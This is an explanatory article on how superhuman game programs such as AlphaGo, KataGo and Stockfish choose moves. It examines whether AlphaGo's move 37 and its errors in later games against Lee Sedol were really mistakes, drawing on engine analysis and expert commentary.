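# Superhuman game-playing moves that experts first judged to be mistakes

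## How strong game programs choose moves, and what counts as a mistake

Computer programs now play backgammon, chess and Go better than any human. The turning point in chess came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. In Go it came in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. A program counts as superhuman if it reliably beats the best human players at its game, even if it doesn't play perfectly.

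Experts who have studied a game for decades sometimes call a program's move a mistake, even though the program beats them. Unless the expert and the program are evaluating the move by different standards, one of them is wrong, and neither the expert's confidence nor the program's record is enough to show which. Resolving such cases requires knowing how the program chooses moves and what "mistake" means.

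### The rules that matter

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player who completely surrounds enemy stones captures and removes them. Whoever controls more territory at the end wins. Players number the lines from the edge inward. Enclosing territory takes fewer stones near the edge, because the edge forms part of the boundary, so most opening moves go on the third line, which secures territory, or the fourth, which builds influence towards the centre. A fifth-line move that presses down on enemy stones gives the opponent a wide strip of territory along the edge. Players traditionally consider that too much to give away.

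Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation points called komi. Komi usually includes a half point, which rules out draws. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in 2026, puts fair komi at about 7.5 points. When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board. Morse estimates that a two-stone handicap, with komi cut to half a point, is worth 18 points or a little more. He says that among the very best players, a one-point mistake could almost be called severe.

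Chess players value the pieces in pawns (about three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook, nine for a queen) and call a side's total its material. In a sacrifice, a player deliberately gives up material for something the total doesn't include, such as an attack on the king. A sound sacrifice can look exactly like a blunder for the first few moves.

### How AlphaGo picks a move

Every position in Go or chess has a correct value, whether or not anyone knows it, which is the outcome if both sides play perfectly from there on. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, writes the value of position s as v*(s). In principle, one can compute it by working backwards from finished games, giving each position the best value that the player to move can reach. But chess has about 35 legal moves a turn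 over some 80 turns, and Go has about 250 over some 150, which comes to roughly 10^360 sequences for Go. That is too many to work through, so AlphaGo estimates the value instead.

AlphaGo begins with the policy prior, a probability assigned to every legal move before the program looks ahead. To produce it, DeepMind trained a neural network to predict the human's next move in nearly 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online Go server. The network predicted correctly 57% of the time on positions held back from training. Because the prior predicts human play, a low prior means that strong humans seldom play such a move, but the move is not necessarily bad.

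A second network, the value network, estimates who will win. DeepMind first trained it on the human games, but it memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million new positions, each from a separate game that the program played against itself, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. The network learned to predict the winner when AlphaGo's own policy plays both sides, which is used as an approximation of perfect play and can differ from it.

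AlphaGo evaluates a position by averaging that estimate with the result of a rollout, in which it plays the position out to the end using a much cruder policy and records who won. The cruder policy takes two microseconds per move, compared with three milliseconds for the full network. In DeepMind's internal tournament, the version that combined the estimate with rollouts won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them.

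The search ties these parts together. AlphaGo runs thousands of simulations from the current position, and in each one it follows the move with the highest score at every step:

score = Q + 5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation the search has found so far after that move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the policy prior, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number of those that took this move. The 5 is DeepMind's setting for how much the search explores.

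Suppose, for example, that a position has two legal moves, A with a prior of 99% and B with a prior of 1%. A's Q stays at +0.10 (a 55% chance of winning), and an untried move starts with a Q of zero. The first 121 simulations all go to A. A then scores 0.546 and B scores 0.550, so the next simulation tries B. If it returns +0.4, B's score rises to 0.68 against A's 0.55, and B gets the next simulation too. If it returns −0.2, B's score falls to 0.08 and the search does not try it again for a long time.

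When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations, because a few unusual results can distort a move's average result more easily than its simulation count. If a different move has the highest average, the match version searches longer. It resigns once its estimated chance of winning drops below 10%.

The program can choose a move that humans almost never play if the move's estimated value is high enough. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) inferred from the published algorithm that move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol must have had a very high value estimate to outweigh its very low prior. Bailey also found nothing in the AlphaGo paper to guarantee that the search tries every legal move even once. If the opponent's best reply has a tiny prior, the search may hardly examine it, and the program can play a move that allows that reply.

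Later programs did not train on human games. AlphaZero, presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Its prior estimates how likely its own search is to choose a move, so a low prior does not indicate that humans would be unlikely to play it.

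Deep Blue used an older design. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, credit its success to, among other things, a chip built for chess search, massive parallelism, extensions that follow selected lines deeper, and a complex evaluation function. Programs of this kind score a position using weighted features that people chose, such as material, king safety and pawn structure. They then search enormous numbers of positions, skipping only branches that they can prove or safely guess to be irrelevant. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer in its match against the European champion Fan Hui. Its designers had little choice but to take a different approach. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, reports that nobody had managed to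 write down heuristics that worked for Go.

A surprising move from a program like Deep Blue probably rests on a concrete line of play, which a patient analyst can follow and check. AlphaGo's surprising moves can be harder to check because they may rest on the value network's estimate of a position far from the end of the game, and that estimate is a single number with no explanation.

### What the number on the screen means

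AlphaGo judges moves by win rate, its estimated probability of winning, regardless of the margin. In Scientific American's example, it would choose a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by 50. Humans usually count points, since nobody can compute a win rate at the board. KataGo, a strong free Go program, estimates both win rate and points and uses both to choose its moves, as Morse explained to Lantz.

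Chess engines traditionally report an advantage in pawns, but the meaning of that unit has changed. The developers of Stockfish, a leading free engine, now define +1.0 as a 50% chance of winning, while 0.0 means an almost certain draw. They changed the definition because the score corresponding to a 50% chance had risen from 1.13 pawns in June 2020 to 1.67 in July 2022, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), a log of the engine's development versions. The same score therefore meant different things in different releases. The 50% figure applies to Stockfish playing itself at a fixed time limit.

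Other sites convert the score differently. A forum thread on the chess site Lichess, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, quotes a formula that turns +1.0 into a win percentage of about 59. On Stockfish's own scale, +1.0 comes to about 75, with nearly all the remaining games drawn and a draw counted as half a win. Anyone who says that a move lowered the win rate by 10% also has to say which formula they used and which players the rate applies to.

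### Three meanings of "mistake"

Chess annotators have never fully agreed on what counts as a mistake. The German grandmaster Robert Hübner gave a question mark only to moves he judged to have turned a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, and two question marks to those that turned a win into a loss. Most writers use the question mark more loosely, for any move clearly worse than another. Objectively bad moves that set a trap get a separate mark.

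A move can be a mistake in at least three senses. A mistake in theory worsens the result under perfect play (v*), either from a win to a draw or a loss, or from a draw to a loss. A mistake by estimate loses points or win rate according to a stronger program. A mistake in practice lowers the player's chance of beating the actual opponent.

In another example with invented numbers, Black is to move in a Go game and will win by 4.5 points if neither side errs. Black is a human, White is somewhat stronger, and a complicated fight is under way.

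| Black's move | Result under perfect play | Cost by a stronger engine's estimate | Chance that this Black beats this White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: continue the fight | Black wins by 4.5 | none | 60% |
| B: settle the fight at a small loss | Black wins by 2.5 | 2 points | 80% |
| C: set a trap | Black loses by 1.5 | 6 points | 85% |

Move A is correct both in theory and by the engine's estimate, but it is the worst practical choice of the three. Move B is a mistake only by the engine's estimate. If the engine reports win rates, even that estimate may barely drop, because a strong engine wins from 2.5 points ahead almost as surely as from 4.5. Move C is a losing mistake in theory, but it is Black's best chance against a White who is likely to miss the refutation. An expert and a program can therefore disagree about a move without either being wrong, if their judgments rest on different definitions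 of a mistake.

Top players make choices like B. The Korean player Shin Jinseo, whom Morse calls the strongest human player in history, won a 2026 handicap game against KataGo by 11.5 points after starting about 18 ahead. Morse thinks Shin gave up much of the difference on purpose to keep the game simple. KataGo has a setting that does the opposite. Its developers trained it against copies of itself that search less, and in this mode it plays aggressive moves that it would normally avoid, on the assumption that a weaker opponent will fail to refute them. Some of those moves may well be mistakes by theoretical standards.

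The estimates can be wrong. Morse, a teacher, guesses that a perfect player with no special knowledge of KataGo's weaknesses would gain less than 14 points on it over a whole game, and probably no more than komi. He bases this partly on how narrowly the top programs beat one another. Even if he is right, a few points are enough to turn a narrow win into a loss, so a move that KataGo estimates will lose no points can still be a mistake in theory.

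### Verdicts and referees

Once the meaning of "mistake" is fixed, an expert's verdict on a move has four possible outcomes. Objecting to a bad move is a correct alarm, and objecting to a sound one is a false alarm. Accepting or even admiring a mistake is a missed error, and accepting a sound move is a correct acceptance. Examples of correct acceptances are hard to collect because nobody writes articles about them, while missed errors are found only if somebody checks moves that no one had questioned.

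Deciding which of the four has occurred requires ground truth, meaning a correct verdict that does not depend on anyone's opinion, or the closest available approximation. Morse gives an example of the difficulty. Studying a game that KataGo played against itself, he concluded that it had blundered by overlooking a clever tactical move about 50 moves ahead. The person who had run the game checked the program's data and found that KataGo had calculated the tactic and played into it as the most complicated way to avoid losing by a point. This refuted Morse's reason for calling the move a blunder, but it did not prove that the move was best.

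The result of a game is the weakest evidence of whether a particular move was a mistake. A game has so many moves that the winner will have made some bad ones and the loser some good ones. Results are also a noisy measure of which player is stronger. When AlphaGo played Fan Hui in October 2015, it won the five formal games 5–0 but the five faster informal games only 3–2. Silver and colleagues equate a one-rank advantage between amateurs with roughly a 79% chance of winning, so the weaker player still wins about one game in five.

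A better test is to play the position out many times after the disputed move and many times after the alternative, then compare the results. In a roughly even position, it takes about 5,000 games for each move to distinguish a difference of two percentage points in win rate from luck. Programs can play that many games but humans cannot, so it is almost never possible to test directly whether a move was a mistake against a particular person on a particular day. The results also depend on the players' habits, so if both sides overlook the same refutation, more games will not reveal it.

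The usual way to judge a move is to check it with a stronger engine, either a newer program or the same one given far more time. The engine can evaluate every alternative within minutes, drawing on training from millions of games. Its evaluation is usually better evidence than repeated play from the position, but several thousand playouts by a strong engine are better evidence than a brief evaluation by the same engine. The stronger engine can also share the blind spots of the program under review, especially if the two were trained in similar ways. Shin Jinseo, commenting on his own championship games, has pointed to KataGo recommendations that he believes are errors and named the move he thinks is correct.

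Only an exact solution can show beyond dispute that a move was a mistake, and only in the theoretical sense. Where a computer can work through every continuation, v* is known. Chess tablebases, for example, store the perfect result of every position with few pieces. For full-sized chess and Go, v* is unknown, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues could report only a belief that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. Most of the moves that experts have argued over were played with many pieces on the board, where the best available check is another program's evaluation.

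## AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol

The second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol took place in Seoul on 10 March 2016, the day after AlphaGo won the first. AlphaGo played Black and Lee played White, with a komi of 7.5 points. Each side had two hours, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds, according to *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), the match blog of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Lee resigned after 211 moves. AlphaGo played move 37, which made the game famous, near the end of the first hour.

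### The position

Go players name a point by its column letter and row number. The columns run from A to T, skipping I, so column Q is the fourth line from the right edge and column P is the fifth.

*AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), a post written on the day of the game for the blog of the Go software SmartGo, describes two earlier moves in which AlphaGo departed from custom. At move 13, AlphaGo played at the top of the board, although professionals in that position always extend along the bottom first. Move 15 was a peep, a move that threatens to cut enemy stones apart, which players usually save for much later. AlphaGo's stones in the lower right therefore still lacked enough support when Lee claimed the right side with move 36 at Q11.

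The expected reply was P7. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a post on the computer-science blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, reports that the match commentator Michael Redmond considered P7 more normal because it would support the stones in the lower right and prepare to dispute White's claim. AlphaGo instead played P10, diagonally below Lee's new stone and one line further from the edge.

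Move 37, at P10, was a shoulder hit against a stone on the fourth line. Players normally make a shoulder hit against a third-line stone. The defender then extends along the third line while the attacker builds a wall on the fourth, and both gain something. Each stone in a row on the third line encloses two points of territory, and each stone in a row on the fourth line encloses three. Hitting a fourth-line stone therefore gives the defender 50% more territory, which players traditionally thought was too much. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* describes P10 as looking at first like a beginner's move, because White could answer at Q10 and firm up the whole right side.

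Lee played P11 instead of answering at Q10. This blocked AlphaGo's path to the top but left the right side open. By the endgame, AlphaGo had forced his boundary back to two lines nearer the edge than the wall he could have built. Kierulf noted that AlphaGo even ended up with ten points of territory there.

### What people said on the day

Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank (9 dan), was commentating in English for DeepMind's broadcast with Chris Garlock, managing editor of the American Go E-Journal. When the move came through, Redmond suspected a transmission error. He put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere. According to Inverse's review of the documentary *AlphaGo*, the announcers blamed Aja Huang, the DeepMind engineer who placed the program's stones on the real board.

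In the most famous expression of alarm during the match, Redmond at first suspected that move 37 had been relayed incorrectly. This still counts as a judgement of the move, because he found a clerical error easier to believe than a strong player choosing that point. But he did not analyse the move and find a refutation.

The line people now quote most often, "I thought it was a mistake", may not be Redmond's. In *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go*, a report for Wired, Metz (2016) writes that one English-language commentator, "a very talented Go player", called the move very surprising, and that the other chuckled and said he thought it was a mistake. If the talented player is Redmond, as seems likely, the quotation belongs to Garlock.

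Redmond gave a fuller opinion the next day in an interview with the American Go E-Journal. He said that the shoulder hit had surprised him and that he was pretty sure it had surprised Lee too. He called the whole game exquisite. He already knew that AlphaGo had won, so his praise is weaker evidence about the move than praise during the game would have been.

Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten the previous October, was also in the building. He told Metz after the game that the move had seemed odd at first, and that it took him about ten seconds to see how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. "It's not a human move," he said, and he repeatedly called it beautiful. Fan was the first professional known to have come to appreciate the move, but he was more familiar with AlphaGo's style than most professionals because he had spent the months before the match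 advising DeepMind and playing against AlphaGo.

The evidence is thin for the widely repeated claim that Chinese professionals laughed at the move. The story goes back at least to *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* (2016), a thread that a user called emeraldemon opened on the Go forum Life in 19x19. On 10 March another user wrote there that he had seen comments about a move that made Gu Li, a Chinese 9-dan, and other Chinese professionals laugh. They had supposedly called it the move of a 4-dan or 5-dan professional. The user did not know which move this was and asked whether it was the shoulder hit. Even if the report is accurate, "4-dan or 5-dan professional" suggests a mediocre move by the standards of the world's elite, not a blunder.

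A third user in the thread disagreed with those who laughed. He pointed out that the Japanese professional Takemiya used to play even higher, on the sixth line, to limit an opponent's territory while he built a huge centre. He thought Takemiya would have approved of the move. The rule against giving away fourth-line territory already had exceptions, at least for players who valued the centre as highly as Takemiya did.

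Lee said little about the move that day. According to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), he told the press conference that he was speechless and had not felt ahead at any point in the game. Redmond thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game but lost ground through a few slack moves. On the American Go Association's stream, a Korean professional named Kim could find no mistakes by Lee except perhaps a failure to start a ko, a fight over a repeatable capture. The three players disagreed so much about who had led and where the game had turned that they were in a poor position to evaluate one quiet move in it.

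### Lee's long think, and errors in later accounts

Lee took far longer than usual to reply. Estimates range from about 12 minutes to just over 15. Metz wrote "nearly 15 minutes", and *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* reports that Lee used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes. The accounts may differ partly because his clock kept running while he was away from the board.

Accounts of that absence differ. In Metz's report, Lee stood up and left the room after the move, and a commentator guessed that he had gone to wash his face. According to a later Gigaom podcast, he left around move 36 to smoke a cigarette, as he often did under pressure, and AlphaGo played move 37 while he was gone. If the podcast is right, Lee did not leave in reaction to move 37, and he spent some of the 15 minutes smoking.

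Other accounts contain more obvious mistakes. DevPulse's *Move 37* says that Lee played black and won the first game. Another web page puts the stone at K10, the exact centre of the board, far from Lee's stone on the right. A reader checking the move with an engine needs the right point and colour, or the engine will evaluate a different position.

### What "1 in 10,000" measured

The best-known number about the move came out in Redmond's interview the next day, when he said that one of the programmers had dug into the files and found a possibility of "something like one in ten thousand". A member of the AlphaGo team explained the figure in the broadcast before game three. After the match, Google stated clearly in a post that, based on DeepMind's data, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human.

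The figure is AlphaGo's policy prior for the move. The human games used to train the network were played by strong amateurs, as a DeepMind team member explains in the film *AlphaGo* (transcribed in Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*). Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* gives their rank as 6 to 9 dan on the online server where they played. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how likely Lee Sedol or Gu Li would be to play the move with an hour on the clock.

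Even so, the estimate was far below chance. With 36 stones on the board and no captures, Black had 325 empty points to choose from, so a player choosing at random would pick P10 about once in 325 tries. The network's estimate for a strong amateur was about 30 times lower, because it had learned that people who know the game avoid this kind of move.

The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how surprising move 37 was, so people are wrong to cite it as evidence of the move's brilliance. The same network would also assign tiny probabilities to countless terrible moves, because strong players don't make them. Google's post gives the same figure for Lee's celebrated move 78 in game four.

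The wording has also changed. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page now says that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", without mentioning a human. AlphaGo ranked the move above every alternative once its search had finished, but a reader could easily conclude from the new wording that AlphaGo itself was unlikely to play the move, or that it had gambled.

### How the search could still choose it

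AlphaGo's search scores each move by its average evaluation plus a bonus that depends on the move's prior probability. A move's bonus grows while the search explores other moves, so the search can eventually try even a move with a tiny prior.

In an example with invented numbers, the leading candidate has a prior of 50% and an evaluation that stays at +0.10, and nearly all simulations go to it. P10 has a prior of 0.01% and, like any untried move, an evaluation of zero.

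| Simulations so far | Score of the leading candidate | Score of P10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

After about 50,000 simulations the two scores meet, and the search tries P10 for the first time. If the evaluation is −0.10, the search doesn't try P10 again for a long time. If it is +0.25, P10's score jumps to about 0.31 and it gets the next simulation too. From then on the prior hardly matters. After ten visits the bonus is down to about 0.01, so P10 keeps receiving simulations only if its evaluations are better than the leading candidate's.

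To be chosen, P10 then has to overtake the other move's simulation count, which takes tens of thousands more simulations. That was feasible, since DeepMind put AlphaGo's speed at about 60,000 positions a second. The search would reach P10 much sooner, after about 5,000 simulations, if the leading candidate's starting evaluation were exactly zero, meaning an even game. These simulation counts are based on the formula published for the version that beat Fan Hui. DeepMind had improved the search before the Seoul match, so the counts illustrate the mechanism but don't reconstruct what happened.

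Redmond's account is consistent with this. He understood from the programmers that the move had been on the edge of AlphaGo's search, and that the program promoted it to first choice after analysing the variations.

AlphaGo needed search to find the move, because its human-trained prior alone would have passed over it. But David Wu, the main developer of KataGo, has argued in an online discussion that the move does not depend on calculating deep tactics. The plausible continuations are few and easy to see. The hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be good for Black over the next 50 to 100 moves, which neither people nor programs can work out by brute force. AlphaGo had to base that judgment mostly on its evaluations at the end of each short line.

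### How good the move was

In September 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (Garlock, 2016) announced detailed commentaries on all five games by Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, another Chinese 9-dan. The commentaries included AlphaGo's assessments of the positions during play. Fan wrote that "we" had found AlphaGo's ideas exciting and inspiring. If the forum report about Gu Li's laughter was true, his opinion had changed a great deal in six months.

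AlphaGo's estimated win rates can show whether it rated its position as favorable after move 37, but not whether that rating was right, because they came from the same value network used to choose the move. An independent check wasn't possible until other people could run stronger programs.

In December 2019 the analysis site AI Sensei ran the game through KataGo, a stronger program than AlphaGo, and published the result as *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). KataGo would have made one exchange first, a move and its reply, and then played the same shoulder hit that had looked like a slip of the hand. By this analysis AlphaGo's timing was slightly off, or at least not KataGo's first choice.

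According to Wu's later account, a recent KataGo network gives the shoulder hit a prior of about 25%, which makes it a natural candidate before any search. But KataGo's evaluation of the position barely changes over move 37 and the two or three moves around it. Lee's reply was also fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good. Wu concludes that move 37 was not a uniquely good or best move.

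AlphaGo's figure of 1 in 10,000 and KataGo's 25% measure different things. AlphaGo's network predicted the moves of strong amateurs, while KataGo's, like AlphaZero's, predicts which moves its own search will favor. The gap between the figures shows how far human habits in 2016 differed from the preferences of a strong program today, while the evidence about the move's quality is the flat evaluation.

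KataGo's design is closely related to AlphaGo's, so its evaluation could reflect a shared blind spot. But move 37 is a matter of judgment, with no critical tactics involved, and Wu considers the programs most reliable in this sort of position. They are far better than humans at weighing small, long-term trade-offs when no sharp fight is going on, and weakest when a result depends on one precise tactical sequence. He says that professionals can still occasionally out-calculate the best programs in sharp positions, but that it is unheard of for one to beat them by better judgment of gradual advantages.

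The best evidence suggests that move 37 was not a mistake, since a stronger engine estimates that it cost Black little or nothing. Wu sees it as a more extreme case of what top professionals do when they find a move that suits one particular position and that strong amateurs would never consider.

### Whether it decided the game

People now make much stronger claims about the move than "sound and surprising". In a March 2016 post, Google called it bold but did not say it had won the game. By 2019, Hassabis was calling it "the critical move that helped AlphaGo win the game" in material for an exhibition at the Barbican Centre in London. Redmond and Garlock's book on AlphaGo, quoted in American Go E-Journal's *LIVE TONIGHT* (2020), calls it "the move heard 'round the go world", though that describes its fame. Google DeepMind calls it "pivotal" on an undated page.

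Hassabis (2026) made the strongest claim for the move at the match's tenth anniversary. In *From games to biology and beyond*, he wrote that professional commentators initially thought it was a mistake but that it "proved to be decisive", and that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win. The next day, the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported this as something that had come to light over time.

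The later engine analysis suggests that move 37 did not decide the game. Under perfect play, a move can at best preserve the result the player already had, so it decides the game only if the alternatives would have given up a win. Wu reports that Black had alternatives about as good.

Hassabis's point about the stone's position is harder to test, and he may be relying on internal analysis that he doesn't describe. But P10 is on the middle row, five lines in from the side, where a stone can affect fighting in several directions, so it would be odd if it never helped during the next hundred moves. To show that it won the game, someone would have to replace move 37 with another good move, play the game out many times, and find that Black did clearly worse. KataGo's nearly flat evaluation is the closest available substitute for that experiment, and it shows no sign of such a difference.

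Testimony from the time doesn't support "decisive" either. Hassabis said on the day that AlphaGo had been confident of victory from the midway point, around move 105 of 211. AlphaGo could have had a smaller advantage earlier, but the midpoint is an odd thing to stress if the game had turned at move 37. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* says outright that move 37 did not win the game, and cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. It is sensibly wary of that evidence, since engines had found many errors in classic chess commentaries and only AlphaGo could then have checked the Go commentators.

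Move 37 may still have won the game by upsetting Lee. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* calls it a blow in human terms, and he spent about a sixth of his remaining time on the reply. On Hassabis's match blog, the Korean 9-dan Yoo Changhyuk attributed the defeat to mistakes Lee made in overtime, when he had a minute per move. So the shoulder hit could have made Lee lose by using up his time, even if it gained nothing on the board. But the same blog records that Lee also went into overtime in each of the three remaining games, including the one he won, so he could evidently run out of time without move 37.

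## AlphaGo's blunders and slack moves in the same match

Three days after move 37, which looked wrong but was probably sound, AlphaGo played moves that looked wrong and were actual mistakes. The program and opponent were the same, as were many of the commentators, so these moves help show how well a surprised expert can tell a deep move from a blunder.

### Lee's wedge in game four

Lee had already lost the match when he played White on 13 March 2016. He took solid territory along the edges, let AlphaGo build a large area of influence in the centre, and planned to invade it late. Go players call this strategy amashi. Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that Redmond thought Lee had been trying it without success since game two.

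By move 77 commentators had begun to think Lee was losing again. He then played a wedge at L11, a stone placed directly between two of AlphaGo's stones, at K11 and M11. AlphaGo answered at K10. Lee's stones in the centre eventually broke out, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

During the game, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had thought it was doing well but "got confused on move 87", as quoted in 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo*. He then corrected himself, writing that the mistake was move 79 and that AlphaGo had only realised it around move 87. In a third message, reported by the Boston broadcaster WGBH (2016), he explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he just meant the output of the value network, which "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87".

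AlphaGo's estimate remained favourable for about eight moves after the error at move 79. It fell at move 87, but the timing of the fall doesn't show which move caused the problem. To identify move 79 as the error, someone had to find a better reply.

The better reply was L10, directly below Lee's stone, which threatens to capture it at once. Kim Myungwan, a Korean 9-dan commentating for the American Go Association, looked for a way to make the wedge work against L10 and found none. Within hours, players were discussing his analysis on the Go forum Life in 19x19, in the thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016).

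### Why the search missed the danger

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a proposal for documenting systems that learn by trial and error, attributes AlphaGo's error to its tree search. According to the paper, the search neglects sequences that seem irrelevant to winning, and Lee's move was so different from the positions AlphaGo had encountered that the program misjudged its importance.

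The neglect follows from AlphaGo's published formula. When the search evaluates several moves as equally good, it divides its simulations among them roughly in proportion to their prior probabilities. DeepMind's figure for Lee's move, L11, was 1 in 10,000, so the move would get about 100 of every million simulations that passed through the position before he played it, unless its early results stood out. In a complicated fight with five plausible moves at each turn, there are 125 ways to play the next three moves, more than 100 simulations can cover.

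AlphaGo also seems to have had little analysis to use once Lee had played the move. One forum user suggested that the program reuses its analysis from earlier turns, so it has plenty for a move it expects but almost none for one it doesn't. Another user linked to a chart showing that AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on move 79. According to DW, Lee thought AlphaGo handled unexpected moves badly and was weaker when it played Black.

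A somewhat longer search at move 79 might not have helped. If the value network still gave Black about a 70% chance of winning several moves into the fight, the search would have relied on the same wrong estimate. The neglected move and the bad evaluation probably both contributed, but these explanations come mostly from outsiders. According to a DeepMind statement from that day, quoted by the Korean site beSUCCESS, it was hard to predict where AlphaGo would have "holes in its knowledge", and hard to find them from internal evaluations alone.

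### The moves that followed

AlphaGo's play got much worse once its estimated chance of winning had fallen. Kierulf, who writes Go software, singled out moves 87 and 161 as threats that don't work. In *Wishful Thinking*, he attributes them to the way the search averages its simulations. AlphaGo can find the correct answer to such a threat, but it also simulates games in which the opponent plays elsewhere, and the threat succeeds in those.

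Suppose AlphaGo estimates its chance of winning at 20%. It considers a threat that would raise the chance to 90% if the opponent ignored it, but lower it to 18% if the opponent answered. If the opponent answers in nine out of ten simulations, the average chance of winning is about 25%, and the threat looks like an improvement. A competent opponent answers every time, so the threat lowers AlphaGo's chance by two percentage points. Kierulf argues that the program should assume the best reply in such cases instead of averaging over good and bad ones.

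Like move 37, these moves surprised people, but they have nothing else in common with it. Anyone who finds the right local answer can refute these threats.

### Whether the commentators called them mistakes

The Verge Today's *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result* says that AlphaGo's baffling moves had commentators wondering whether they were mistakes or unusual strategies that would eventually work. ZME Science (2016) reports that the commentators would have classified several moves as mistakes, but held back because AlphaGo had already played extremely unusual moves and won. Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* gives a similar account. The last two cite The Verge, so the three reports may rest on little more than one account, and none of them identifies the moves that caused the doubt.

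The hesitation was reasonable, because after game two a commentator had good grounds to give less weight to a move's strangeness. But the same caution made real errors harder to identify. According to these reports, the question was settled by messages from Hassabis, who could see AlphaGo's evaluation when the commentators could not. Song Taegon, a Korean 9-dan quoted on Hassabis's match blog, said after this game that people had started to rethink moves they used to regard as bad.

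Kim's analysis shows that an expert could do better without access to the program's numbers. Judging move 79 depended on whether a particular group of stones could escape, which a strong player can work out move by move, while there was nothing comparable to calculate for move 37.

### Whether move 78 really worked

The experts were much quicker to praise Lee's move than to condemn AlphaGo's. On the day of the game, Redmond called move 78 really brilliant and said it had enabled Lee to win. Gu Li called it a "divine move". Garlock reports that by the following day, Redmond had reviewed the game carefully and was convinced the move "didn't actually work".

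Other professionals came to the same conclusion. The forum thread reports that Zhang Dongyue, a Chinese 5-dan, couldn't find a good continuation for White after L10. Cho Hyeyeon, a Korean 9-dan, wrote that White's move didn't work even though it combined several weaknesses in Black's position. An Younggil, a Korean 8-dan who had called the move brilliant, posted the line he considered strongest for Black, which also begins with L10. He said he hadn't seen L10 while watching the game. Solomon checked recordings of Gu Li and of Ke Jie, another leading Chinese player, and found that neither had covered L10, so their enthusiasm was not evidence that White's move survived the best reply.

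In one variation of this line posted in the thread, White gives up the breakout but reduces Black's territory at the top by about 10 points and gains about 15 on the right. The player who proposed it thought White's game would be difficult but close enough to continue.

Later engine analysis supported the sceptics. According to an encyclopedia article hosted by O'Reilly, Aja Huang said in June 2016 that DeepMind had patched the weakness, and that AlphaGo now answered move 78 correctly and kept Black's advantage. In January 2020, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reported that another program, KataGo, would also keep a comfortable lead after the move. AI Sensei sells game analysis and its note gave no figures, but the result matches what several professionals had worked out by hand.

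Move 78 was still not a mistake. If Black was already winning, no move by White could make the theoretical result worse, and a losing player does best to set the opponent the hardest problem available. Solomon first called the move the strongest possible bluff, then withdrew the word "bluff" because Lee had apparently played the best move he had. According to a forum user's translation from Korean, Lee said at the press conference that he had searched for another move and found none, and that the praise puzzled him. The experts were right that the move was an excellent practical choice, but wrong if they meant that it won by force. *Learning to Play* records it as "considered a brilliant move", which accurately describes its reputation.

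AlphaGo's reply at K10, move 79, is much harder to justify. If the analysis of L10 is right, Black had a winning position and lost much or all of its advantage in one move. That makes move 79 a mistake by estimate and in practice, and quite possibly in theory.

### The group that died in game five

Two days later Lee played Black, at his own request. Fan's commentary *Game 5*, written with analysis by Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, gives the best account of AlphaGo's win-rate estimates during the game. AlphaGo's estimated win rate was 56% at move 26. Lee then tried to capture a group of white stones, and Fan writes that the game would have been decided immediately if the group had escaped.

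By move 57, many live commentators had found that White could connect the stones and that Black had no good way to kill them. AlphaGo instead played move 58, Lee replied at 59, and the group died.

Opinions that day varied, even within DeepMind. Redmond thought the trouble had begun at move 48, which looked to him like a mistake similar to the one in game four. According to Hassabis's match blog, an early move had looked like a mistake but could have been creative and effective. Hassabis was blunter on Twitter, where he marvelled that AlphaGo had come back from "the initial big mistake" (Fortune, 2016).

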